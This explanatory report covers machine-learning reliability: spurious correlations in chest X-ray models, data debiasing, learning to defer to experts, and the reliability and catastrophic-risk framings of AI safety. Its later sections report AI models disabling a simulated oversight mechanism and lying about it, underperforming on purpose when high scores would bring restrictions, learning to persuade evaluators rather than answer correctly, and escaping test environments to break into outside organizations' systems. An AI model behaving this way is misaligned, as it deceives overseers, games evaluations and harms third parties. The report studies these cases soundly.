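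Her group has since challenged the assumption that spurious correlations rarely do much harm. Many researchers had assumed this because models with better standard scores usually do better on new data too, as in Taori and colleagues' tests. But a model with a better average can still be the worse choice for some patients. Suppose model A is right for 95% of one group of patients and 60% of another, while model B is right for 85% and 72%. If the first group makes up 60% of patients, A averages 81% and B about 80%, but B is more accurate for the other 40% of patients.

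In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such groups. They trained thousands of models in one setting and tested them in another, then used an algorithm to select test cases on which the models that scored better in the first setting did worse. These cases sometimes made up more than half of the test data. Ghassemi told MIT EECS that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. For example, some chest X-ray models that were better overall were worse for patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

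Because the algorithm searches for failures, these percentages show how much worse results can be on some cases than on average, and they are not typical failure rates. The selected cases had recognizable content in common, which makes it less likely that the algorithm had merely collected cases that failed by chance.

A model's cutoffs, the scores above which it reports a condition, can also work poorly at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, one model trained on NIH X-rays still ranked patients well on another hospital's X-rays, with an average AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.857 on NIH data. But with cutoffs chosen on NIH data, it detected only 0.8% of the new hospital's patients with edema, or excess fluid, compared with 42.4% of those in the NIH data. The hospital could probably fix much of this by choosing new cutoffs on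 its own labeled scans, but that would not help patients whom the model ranks wrongly.

Some of the affected groups are defined by clinical context rather than by age, sex or race. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) grouped patients by how likely they were to have a condition before anyone looked at the X-ray. For enlarged hearts, the models did far worse on the quarter of patients least expected to have the condition. A doctor might want the most help with those patients, because an unexpected condition is easy to overlook.

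### Removing the examples that do the most harm

If particular training examples cause a model's failures, a developer can delete those examples. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), members of Madry's and Ghassemi's groups, tried this in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*. They judged models by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst. One task was to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity is young or old. Young women and old men outnumbered old women and young men four to one in the training data, so gender was a spurious clue to age. An ordinary model's worst-group accuracy was only 56.7%.

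The usual remedy is to balance the groups, which here meant discarding 30,000 of the 40,000 pictures in the larger groups. D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each training example i raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer on each of a set of validation images, which the developer has kept out of training.
2. Average these effects over the validation images of each group g. Call the result τ(g, i).
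3. Combine the groups into one score, A(i) = Σ w(g) × τ(g, i), with weights w(g) that are proportional to exp(loss on group g) and add up to 1.
4. Delete every example with a negative score and train a new model on the rest.

Groups with a higher loss therefore get more weight. Suppose there are only two groups, and the model's loss is 1.0 on old women and 0.2 on old men. Their weights are then 0.69 and 0.31. A picture that helps by 0.2 on old men and hurts by 0.3 on old women scores 0.31 × 0.2 − 0.69 × 0.3 = −0.145, so the developer deletes it.

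Measuring each picture's effect by retraining the model without it would take tens of thousands of runs. Jain and colleagues instead estimated these effects from gradients, averaged over 100 models, each trained on half the data. Training that many models still takes a lot of computing when the model is large.

The researchers compared D3M with ordinary training and with GroupDRO, which trains a model to improve its accuracy on the group where it performs worst but needs a group label for every training example. D3M needs group labels only for the validation data, and a variant called Auto-D3M needs none.

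| Task | Spurious clue | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old face | Gender | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 74.8% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 90.6% |
| Land bird or waterbird | Background | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Words such as "not" | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 77.7% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies. D3M did much better than ordinary training and roughly matched GroupDRO while using much less information. On the bird task, another method that used only validation labels did slightly better, at 89.0%.

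The most harmful pictures included many of people labeled both "young" and "gray hair". Some of these labels were wrong, such as when platinum-blond hair was labeled gray. Wrong labels and spurious correlations can therefore occur in the same pictures, and a developer who looks through the deleted pictures may learn what went wrong in the labeling.

D3M protects only the groups that someone has labeled in the validation data. Auto-D3M looks for groups by finding images whose predictions depend on unusual training examples, but no method can protect every possible group, because any imperfect model has zero accuracy on the group made up of its own errors. Deleting data also can't make up for missing data, so a hospital with no X-rays of young patients with pneumonia has to collect some or rely on other safeguards, such as passing doubtful cases to a clinician. The tests used standard datasets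 with known groups, so they are weak evidence that the improvement would last in a new setting.

### Statistical bias and unfairness

Statistical bias is an error that consistently goes in one direction, like the one that made ImageNet-v2 too hard. Unfairness means that one group of people has good reason to complain of worse treatment than another. The group on which a model does worst in D3M's tests might be old women or waterbirds photographed on land, but the question of fairness arises only for the women. A measurement can reveal a difference between groups, but someone still has to judge whether it is unjust.

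Correcting the data does not always make a model fair. A hospital's complete and accurate records might show that doctors gave one group of patients less pain relief than others with the same injuries. A model that predicts the doctors' decisions perfectly would recommend less pain relief for that group. Since the records contain no errors to correct, developers would have to train the model toward a different goal, such as the relief each patient needs.

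Ghassemi also warned, in Community Jameel's *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities*, that language models that give medical advice could offer some patients "much less supportive guidance based purely on their perceived race". She hoped developers would work on gaps in health care instead of improving performance by another percentage point on tasks that doctors already do well.

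A model can also treat groups alike when its data are wrong. If the NIH's emphysema labels are wrong equally often for men and women, a model trained on them may have the same error rate for both and still detect the wrong condition. A developer can also equalize accuracy by making the model worse for the group it serves better, without improving it for anyone.

A single repair can serve both purposes when missing data cause the unequal treatment, as with the younger pneumonia patients. But the benefit may not carry over elsewhere. Ghassemi's group retrained medical models to make them fairer, and according to MIT's health sciences and technology program, HST, this worked best for patients from the same hospital as the training data. At other hospitals, the gaps between groups reappeared. The researchers advised anyone adopting an outside model to evaluate it thoroughly on their own patients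 first.

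## Helping people judge when to trust a model

A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients must still decide how its doctors should use each output. According to its mission statement, the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning wants systems that people without machine-learning expertise can understand and work with. A model's average accuracy gives these people little help with an individual case. Madry told Martineau that users must be able to measure the reliability of each output. He also said that networks are hard to interpret because each prediction comes from a web of decisions by hundreds or thousands of nodes.

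One approach is to make the model easier to understand. According to MIT News, Madry had developed models that showed how much particular pixels influenced a prediction, and researchers could then adjust the models to focus on recognizable features such as an animal's snout, ears and tail. Madry was more cautious in his *Robust ML* slides. Models often reach their answers in ways people don't, so a correct explanation may be incomprehensible. Worse, an explanation may be easy to follow only because it was designed to make sense to people. He recommended more realistic goals, rigorous tests of whether a method meets them, and tools that "empower" people instead of automating their work. One such tool looks for the kinds of input on which a model consistently fails, such as cats photographed outdoors.

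### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define trust as believing that a system will keep to a "contract", the behavior the user expects of it, and accepting the risk that it won't. A loan officer trusts a credit-scoring model when she acts on a score knowing that the applicant could still default. Trust is "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. A doctor might rely on an accurate model only because she likes the company that makes it, and would keep relying on it if the next version were worse.

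A model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question can still be useful if an explanation shows that it is usually right about certain kinds of cases, because a user can sensibly trust it on those. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct requires being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones, not just believing that it performs well on average.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans, 800 of common conditions and 200 of rare ones. It errs on 2% of the common cases and 30% of the rare ones, and a doctor errs on 10% of each. If the doctor accepts every answer from the model, there are 16 + 60 = 76 errors, or 7.6%. If she ignores the model, she makes 100 errors, or 10%. If she uses the model's answer for the common cases and her own for the rare ones, there are 16 + 20 = 36 errors, or 3.6%.

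Over-reliance therefore adds 40 errors, all on patients with rare conditions, and under-reliance adds 64, all on patients with common ones. The model is equally trustworthy throughout, so the extra errors come from how the doctor uses it.

### Learning to defer

Reducing the error rate to 3.6% requires recognizing the rare cases. Deferral assigns this task to software, which answers some cases itself and passes the others to a person. Online platforms already work roughly this way when an algorithm removes obviously inappropriate posts and human moderators review the rest.

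In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag worked out how to train a system that learns when to defer to an expert. MIT CSAIL listed Hussein Mozannar in November 2022 as a member of both the Center and Sontag's Clinical Machine Learning Group, but the paper credits only a grant from the National Science Foundation.

The system has a classifier h, which predicts a label, and a deferral rule r, which is 1 if the expert should decide and 0 if the classifier should. Let m be the expert's answer. The aim is to make the error rate of the whole system as low as possible:

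L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases the system keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. The best rule defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. In the hospital example, the doctor's 90% accuracy is below the model's 98% on common cases and above its 70% on rare ones, so the rule defers only the rare ones. A designer can add a penalty for the expert's time. If a consultation counted as a quarter of an error, deferring the rare cases would no longer be worthwhile, because it prevents only a fifth of an error per case on average.

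The obvious method is to train the classifier on all the data, train another model to estimate how often the expert is right, and defer to the expert whenever their estimated chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. This works with unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, but it can fail with a limited one. Mozannar and Sontag illustrated this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate labels with a straight line. The expert gets every case in the larger group right, but no line works for that group, while a line works well for the smaller one. A classifier trained on both groups probably fits neither well, because much of its training goes into cases that the expert should handle anyway. If the engineer trains the classifier and the rule for deferring together, the classifier can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

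An algorithm can't easily minimize L directly, because a tiny adjustment to a model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and so gives no hint of which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimize and leads to the same best decisions. They gave the network one extra output, "defer", and converted all its outputs into shares p that add up to 1. The loss on each training example is

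−log p(y) − 1{m = y} × log p(defer)

Training always rewards the network for giving a larger share to the correct label. If the expert also got the example right, training rewards a larger share for "defer" as well, which competes with the label's share. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each label's share becomes proportional to its chance of being correct, and the share for "defer" becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being right. Suppose a common case has two possible labels, with chances of 0.98 and 0.02, and the expert's chance is 0.90. The shares are then about 0.52 and 0.01 for the labels and 0.47 for "defer", so the network answers. In a rare case where the labels' chances are 0.70 and 0.30 and the expert's is still 0.90, the shares are about 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the network defers.

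### Results with simulated experts

Mozannar and Sontag compared their method with the obvious one on several tasks. The figures are the accuracy of the whole system, including the expert's answers:

| Task | Simulated expert | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2,000 training images | Perfect on five of the ten classes, guesses on the rest | 70.1% | 62.3% |
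| CIFAR-10 photographs, few expert labels | Imitates an average human annotator | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | Less accurate on tweets in African-American English | 92.9% | 92.4% |

The advantage was largest when data were scarce. The second task is the most realistic, because the simulated expert's answers came from real people's labels. Having that expert label every image would give 95.2% accuracy, and the separately trained system did no better. The jointly trained system was about one percentage point more accurate, and it was right on 99.2% of the images it labeled itself. But it labeled only 52% of the images, compared with 79% for the other system, so it saved less human work.

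On chest X-rays, the joint system's best AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher, depending on the condition. The expert was also simulated, and was always right when the image showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. The experiment shows that the method can exploit differences in an expert's accuracy, but real radiologists' mistakes are less regular, so it doesn't show how much a hospital would gain.

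A classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, and the two false-positive rates differed by 0.226. The gap was 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups of tweets, but it rose to 0.449 when the separately trained system combined the classifier and the expert. Joint training did not significantly reduce such gaps, so a designer has to check the fairness of the whole system even after checking each part.

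The method's mathematical guarantee also assumes an unrestricted network, although the strongest argument for joint training concerns restricted ones. In 200 trials on artificial data with straight-line classifiers, the joint method beat the separate one by 6.4 percentage points on average after Mozannar and Sontag changed the loss to ignore the labels of examples the expert got right. With the original loss, it did no better. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that later losses built on this one still lack a guarantee for restricted models, even with a single expert. Researchers have meanwhile moved on to harder versions of the problem, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on several experts, deliberate attacks and language models.

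### When the rule picks the wrong cases

In the hospital example, the 3.6% error rate assumes a perfect rule. Let a be the share of common cases that the rule wrongly defers and b the share of rare cases that it wrongly keeps. The error rate, in percent, is then

3.6 + 6.4a + 4b

If the rule misjudges a tenth of each kind of scan, the error rate rises to about 4.6%, and the doctor has to read 26% of the scans instead of 20%. If it misjudges about 38% of each kind, the error rate is the same as using the model alone. A rule no better than a coin toss gives 8.8%, which is worse than the model alone. A rule that misjudges every scan gives 14%, which is worse than either the model or the doctor alone.

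A rule can go this wrong if the model is confident about cases unlike any in its training data. A new scanner might make common conditions look different from the training data and rare ones look similar to it. The doctor's 10% error rate may also rise when every scan she sees is hard or when the hospital is unusually busy.

### Teaching people a model's weak spots

When law or professional rules require a person to make the final decision, that person has to learn when to rely on the model. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach this to crowdworkers who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. Their simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine examples, saw whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a lesson from each. For each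 of 15 test questions, they then either answered themselves or let the AI answer without seeing what it would say.

The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 on average, barely more than an untaught group's 57.6, though the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. The half of the taught group who wrote accurate lessons, such as that the AI was good at a particular topic, scored 62.8, while the other half scored 53.5. Some of that difference may reflect ability or attention, because the split between the halves was not random.

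In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to write lessons on when to rely on an AI. Participants judged, with an AI's help, whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. From the answers of 25 people, an algorithm found ten groups of similar images on which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, for example as highways at night without other cars. New participants practiced on an image from each group, then learned how accurate people and the AI were on similar images and whether to use the AI's answer for them. They repeated the images they got wrong.

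Each condition had 50 participants, who judged 20 images. The team ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice exam questions and the language model GPT-3.5. All participants first received basic facts about the AI, including its average accuracy. In some conditions, they also saw a recommendation for each case on whether to use the AI's answer.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
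| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Without lessons, people using the AI did slightly worse on the traffic light task than either people or the AI alone. Lessons raised their score by 5.4 points, which put them ahead of both, and cut their time per image from 7.8 seconds to 5.9. Lessons did not help on the exam questions, perhaps because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants and its explanations often indicated uncertainty.

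The traffic-light result was only just statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042), so it needs repeating. No other use of lessons or recommendations in either experiment significantly improved on giving people the AI without them. Recommendations may have failed because they gave people one more piece of advice to weigh without teaching them anything about the model.

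### Whether explanations improve decisions

Software can attach an explanation to every answer, so explanations look simpler than lessons. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes the research on how explanations affect reliance as conflicting, and recent experiments have also produced mixed results.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three-quarters also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations did not meaningfully change people's accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

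*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a slightly better result, with explanations raising the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy can therefore improve because people follow a mostly correct model more often, even if they get no better at spotting errors. In the hospital example, this extra reliance would do harm in the rare cases.

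Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5% of questions correctly, while those who also read its explanation answered 72.5% correctly. The explanations helped people accept the AI's correct answers and recover from its wrong ones. People recovered from wrong answers 47.5% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without them.

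The difference is probably that readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, but can't determine a stranger's income from a list of facts about him. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this interpretation. Its reanalysis of two earlier studies found that explanations helped people detect deceptive text. Explanations did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost no information people didn't already have.

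Other kinds of help may work better for a doctor who can't check the model's reasoning. One is a confidence score that is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. Rabanser's group at Princeton called this property discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate and found that better discrimination made people using the AI more likely to outperform both the AI alone and their own unaided work.

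Another option is to have the person and the AI judge each case separately, then combine their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found this more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. For dermatologists, adding explanations to AI advice did not improve accuracy, while combining independent judgments raised it by three percentage points. The method did worse on some tests with fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time and had little to contribute.

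### Products built from several firms' parts

Deferral rules, lessons and explanations all depend on someone knowing the model well. The company that sells an AI product may not know the model well, because other organizations supplied parts of the product. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences. Andrew Ilyas and Madry are among its co-authors, and it lists Madry under his MIT department, not the Center.

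Their example is an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One company trains a general language model, and the app's developer then fine-tunes it (trains it further for this task) on data from two unrelated hospitals. Suppose a summary leaves out a patient's drug allergy. The cause could be the language model, one hospital's records or the fine-tuning, and it is hard to tell which from the finished model because training blends their contributions. Nobody can take one hospital's records out of the trained model and test them, as an engineer could with a failed car brake, so it is hard to decide who should fix the error or pay for the harm.

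The developer also knows its direct suppliers better than its suppliers' suppliers. If the language model had already learned from the same hospital records, the app might be overconfident on similar cases, and the developer would have no reason to look for the problem. When the maker of the language model updates the model, the app may also behave differently in ways the developer can't reverse. A deferral rule fitted to the old version could then send the doctor the wrong cases, and anything she had learned about the app would be out of date.

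Explanations can become less accurate at each step too. Hopkins and colleagues considered a hiring tool that relies on other firms' software to process applications. If the law requires the employer to explain a rejection, it has to combine an explanation of its own model with those its suppliers provide. Each explanation estimates how much a small change in an input would change the output. To link them, the employer multiplies the estimates together, as in the chain rule of calculus, and the errors multiply too. For a chain of d models, the expected squared error of the final explanation can be as large as

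C^(d − 1) × (error of the first supplier's explanation) + (a term that also grows with d)

where C depends on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. If C were 2, a chain of five models could multiply the first supplier's error by 16.

In simulations with small networks and artificial data, explanations assembled this way differed more from those computed with access to every model as the chain got longer or each model had more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed the assembled explanation would have had to change more about her application to get a different decision. The simulations don't show how large the effect is in real products. An employer could reduce it by querying its suppliers' models hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation, but that would be expensive. Hopkins and colleagues argue that a law requiring explanations must either limit the size of the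 chain or demand greater accuracy from suppliers as it grows.

A supplier's design choices can also restrict its customers. The team trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from waterbirds, first building base models under various fairness requirements and then fine-tuning them under others. Fine-tuning could undo the original requirement, but the stricter that requirement had been, the more accuracy the final model lost in meeting the second developer's fairness standard. The team fine-tuned only the last layer of each network, which limited how much the second developer could change, so the effect might be smaller if more of the network were retrained. They do not conclude that suppliers should ignore fairness, since that choice also affects customers.

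A hospital that buys such an app can partly protect itself by repeating its own tests whenever any component changes, much as the readiness levels for machine learning require. To do this, it needs each supplier to announce changes and the developer to pass the news on.

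## How reliability differs from safety against catastrophe

The mission statement of the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning expresses the reliability framing, the view that the main task is to make AI systems dependable in actual use. For example, a hospital that retests an app after every change can catch failures that are common enough to appear in its tests and mild enough to fix. Some people in the field worry more about failures that are too rare to appear in tests and too severe to fix. They hold the catastrophic-risk framing, the view that the main task is to prevent AI from causing very large or irreversible harm.

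### The catastrophic-risk framing from 2016 to 2026

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, uses a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might disturb its surroundings while pursuing its goal, or game its reward function, the formula that scores its behavior. The list also includes robustness to distribution shift, because a robot in an unfamiliar building might make bad decisions without any sign that something was wrong. These failures would not threaten civilization in a cleaning robot, but some of the problems could get worse as AI improves. The paper notes, for example, that dangerous forms of reward hacking may be possible only for fairly sophisticated agents.

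*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) proposes an outline of the field with four problems. The first is robustness, the ability to withstand hazards. The others are monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering systems toward intended goals) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in deployment). Hendrycks defined safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare events, some with extreme effects. The outline concentrates on cases where greater capabilities can be expected to reduce safety. For example, a model that helps people break into computers will become more dangerous as the technology improves, whereas one that misreads blurred scans will probably get better.

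*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Malfunctions are either reliability failures or loss of control. Reliability is the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, and typical failures are invented facts, faulty code and bad medical advice. In one study the report cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

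Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible. Bengio and colleagues write that, for loss of control to occur, a system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities.

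Under the definition of reliability in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system that escapes its developer's control is also unreliable. Loss of control differs from other reliability failures in how severe it is and how hard it is to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar separation, covering loss-of-control risk in its chapter on risk assessment and the building of reliable systems in another.

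### Five points of difference

| | Reliability framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | The system does not do its specified job | The system causes very large or irreversible harm, or helps someone cause it, even while doing its specified job |
| How people count harm | Failure rate times cost, over many uses | Size and permanence of the worst plausible outcomes, even unlikely ones |
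| When harm can begin | At deployment | As soon as a model can affect the outside world, including in training and tests |
| Who the adversary is | Chance, and outsiders who attack the system | Also the system's own users, and possibly the system itself |
| Whether people can learn from failures | Yes, by fixing them in the next version | From small failures and near misses, but perhaps not from the worst case |

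These are differences of emphasis, and one person can hold both views.

A system can fail because its specification is wrong. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever, which would be perfect performance as measured by its reward. The same robot would show a failure of robustness if it broke a vase because it had never encountered one. An engineer concerned with reliability would want to prevent both failures, and would rewrite the reward to rule out puncturing the bag. The catastrophic-risk framing gives more weight to the possibility that nobody notices the wrong specification until a powerful system has acted on it.

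The Center's mission statement also calls for robustness to "adversarial corruptions". But in research on adversarial examples, the attacker is a person and the model is the target. In the catastrophic-risk framing, the model can also be the attacker's tool, or it can work against the people who oversee it. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

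This possibility weakens the evidence from testing. The rule of three assumes that trials resemble actual use. An image classifier cannot treat a test differently from real use, but leading language models can now often tell when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a thousand clean trials reveal little about how it behaves in actual use.

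Policymakers also can't always wait to learn from failures. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It is severe when nobody could reverse the harm, but mild for a photo-sorting program, whose owner can observe its errors for a year before deciding what to do.

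### Two systems with the same expected loss

Suppose people use a system a million times a year, and it fails once in 10,000 uses at a cost of $1,000 each time. It will fail about 100 times a year, for an expected loss of $100,000. Another system never fails in small ways but has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a loss of $100 billion. Its expected loss is also $100,000 a year. Someone who compared only expected losses would have no reason to prefer either system.

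The owner of the system with small failures can check its expected loss from experience. If the failures are independent, there will usually be between 80 and 120 in a year, so she can estimate the expected loss to within about 20% from one year's records. If an update doubles the failure rate, she will see about 17 failures the next month instead of eight.

The owner of the system with the rare disaster will almost certainly see no disaster. Suppose the true risk is one in a thousand a year, which makes the expected loss $100 million a year. The chance of ten years without a disaster is still 99%, compared with 99.999% if the risk is one in a million. Ten quiet years therefore barely help her tell which risk she faces. By the rule of three, she would need three million years of operation without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in a million a year. She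 could not shorten the wait by running a million copies for three years, because the copies would share the same flaws and their failures would not be independent. A single disaster during the test would also cost $100 billion.

Any estimate must therefore come from reasoning about how the disaster could happen. One way to do this is to estimate each of the three conditions for loss of control separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has the necessary capabilities in a given year, a 1% chance that such a system would use them against human control, and a 0.1% chance that it would then have the opportunity. Multiplying these gives a chance of one in a million. But if each guess is ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of uncertainty estimates and detailed threat models among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

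Doubt about the probability can also raise the expected loss. If an analyst is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance it is one in 10,000, her expected loss is about $1.09 million a year. More than 90% of that comes from the one-in-10,000 case, which she considers unlikely.

The losses also fall on different people. A company worth $1 billion could pay for a hundred small failures a year out of its revenue, but it could cover at most 1% of a $100 billion loss before going bankrupt. Its own expected loss from the rare disaster is therefore only $1,000 a year, and other people bear the remaining $99,000. Without legal intervention, the company has little financial reason to spend more than $1,000 a year on prevention.

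### A car that misses an obstacle

If a self-driving car hits a parked truck because its software did not detect the truck, that is a reliability failure on all five points. The car failed at its specified job. The crash may be terrible for the people in it, but the harm is limited and nobody intended it. It happened during deployment, and engineers can study the recordings and correct the software.

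An ordinary defect could cause large-scale harm if it affected many systems at once, even without a malicious person or a system with the wrong goal. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a faulty update could make 100,000 of them miss the same kind of obstacle on the same day. The engineers would learn of the defect only after a great many crashes. A company can reduce this risk by updating a few hundred cars first. Bengio and colleagues warn of similar correlated failures among AI agents built on the same model.

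### A model that helps a malicious user

When a model gives a criminal accurate help, it works as its user wants, and making it more dependable makes the harm worse. Suppose a crime takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises the crime's chance of success from about 12% to about 82%.

Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to Bengio and colleagues. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic revealed that an attacker had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against at least 17 organizations, according to Wikipedia. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

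Whether such a model has failed depends on whose intentions count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as doing what the developer or user intends, but here the two want different things. If the developer's specification includes refusing dangerous requests, a successful jailbreak is a reliability failure, just as an infusion pump fails when it delivers a deadly dose that it was required to refuse. In that case, research on robustness to hostile inputs serves both reliability and safety against catastrophe.

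But this solution works only while a well-meaning developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where its safeguards are easier to remove and the developer can't recall it. The developer could also be the malicious user. If a government built a model to attack another country's power grid and the attack succeeded, the model would have worked reliably.

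### A competent agent with the wrong goal

A system can also keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, because it drew the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location in the levels of a video game. When they tested the agent on levels where they had moved the coin, it ignored the coin and went to the old location.

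During training, the agent earned the same reward for going to the coin as for going to that location, so the reward could not favor the intended goal. Madry's example of planes photographed against blue sky has the same ambiguity, but the coin agent has to act over many steps, so it can remain skilled while pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its skill in the new levels might have got stuck on the way. This agent could still find its way around, and it used that ability to reach the wrong place. Counting the coins it collected would have revealed the problem, but testing how well it moved through the levels would not.

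A reliability engineer could fairly describe this as distribution shift. Moving the coin in a test exposes the fault, and varying its location in training should help. If the coin were elsewhere in 1% of training levels, an agent that always went to the usual place would lose about 1% of its reward, so training would at least push it toward the coin itself. Bengio and colleagues also mention more varied training environments as a promising approach to misalignment.

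The catastrophic-risk framing adds the concern that a system pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage as it becomes more capable. A delivery robot that gets lost in a new city is merely useless, but one that finds its way perfectly while pursuing the wrong goal can do harm. It might also conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown if either helped it reach that goal. The coin agent did neither, and the experiment used only a simple game, but it is evidence that skills can carry over to a new setting when the intended goal does not.

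The reward itself can also be wrong, which is called goal misspecification. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Having the same evaluators check again would not have revealed the problem, because the systems had become good at convincing them. Someone would have needed to check the answers independently.

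### Harm during testing

In July 2026 two companies disclosed that models had caused harm during tests. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to the test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

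The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. This low rate is a poor estimate of the risk. Four of the six runs hit the same organization in the same test scenario, so they were not independent. The rate also depended on a setup mistake that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about, and it could be quite different with another setup.

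None of these runs was a deployment in the usual sense. The readiness levels for machine learning put testing before deployment so the results can inform the decision to deploy. Testing first protects outsiders only if the tests can't affect them. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

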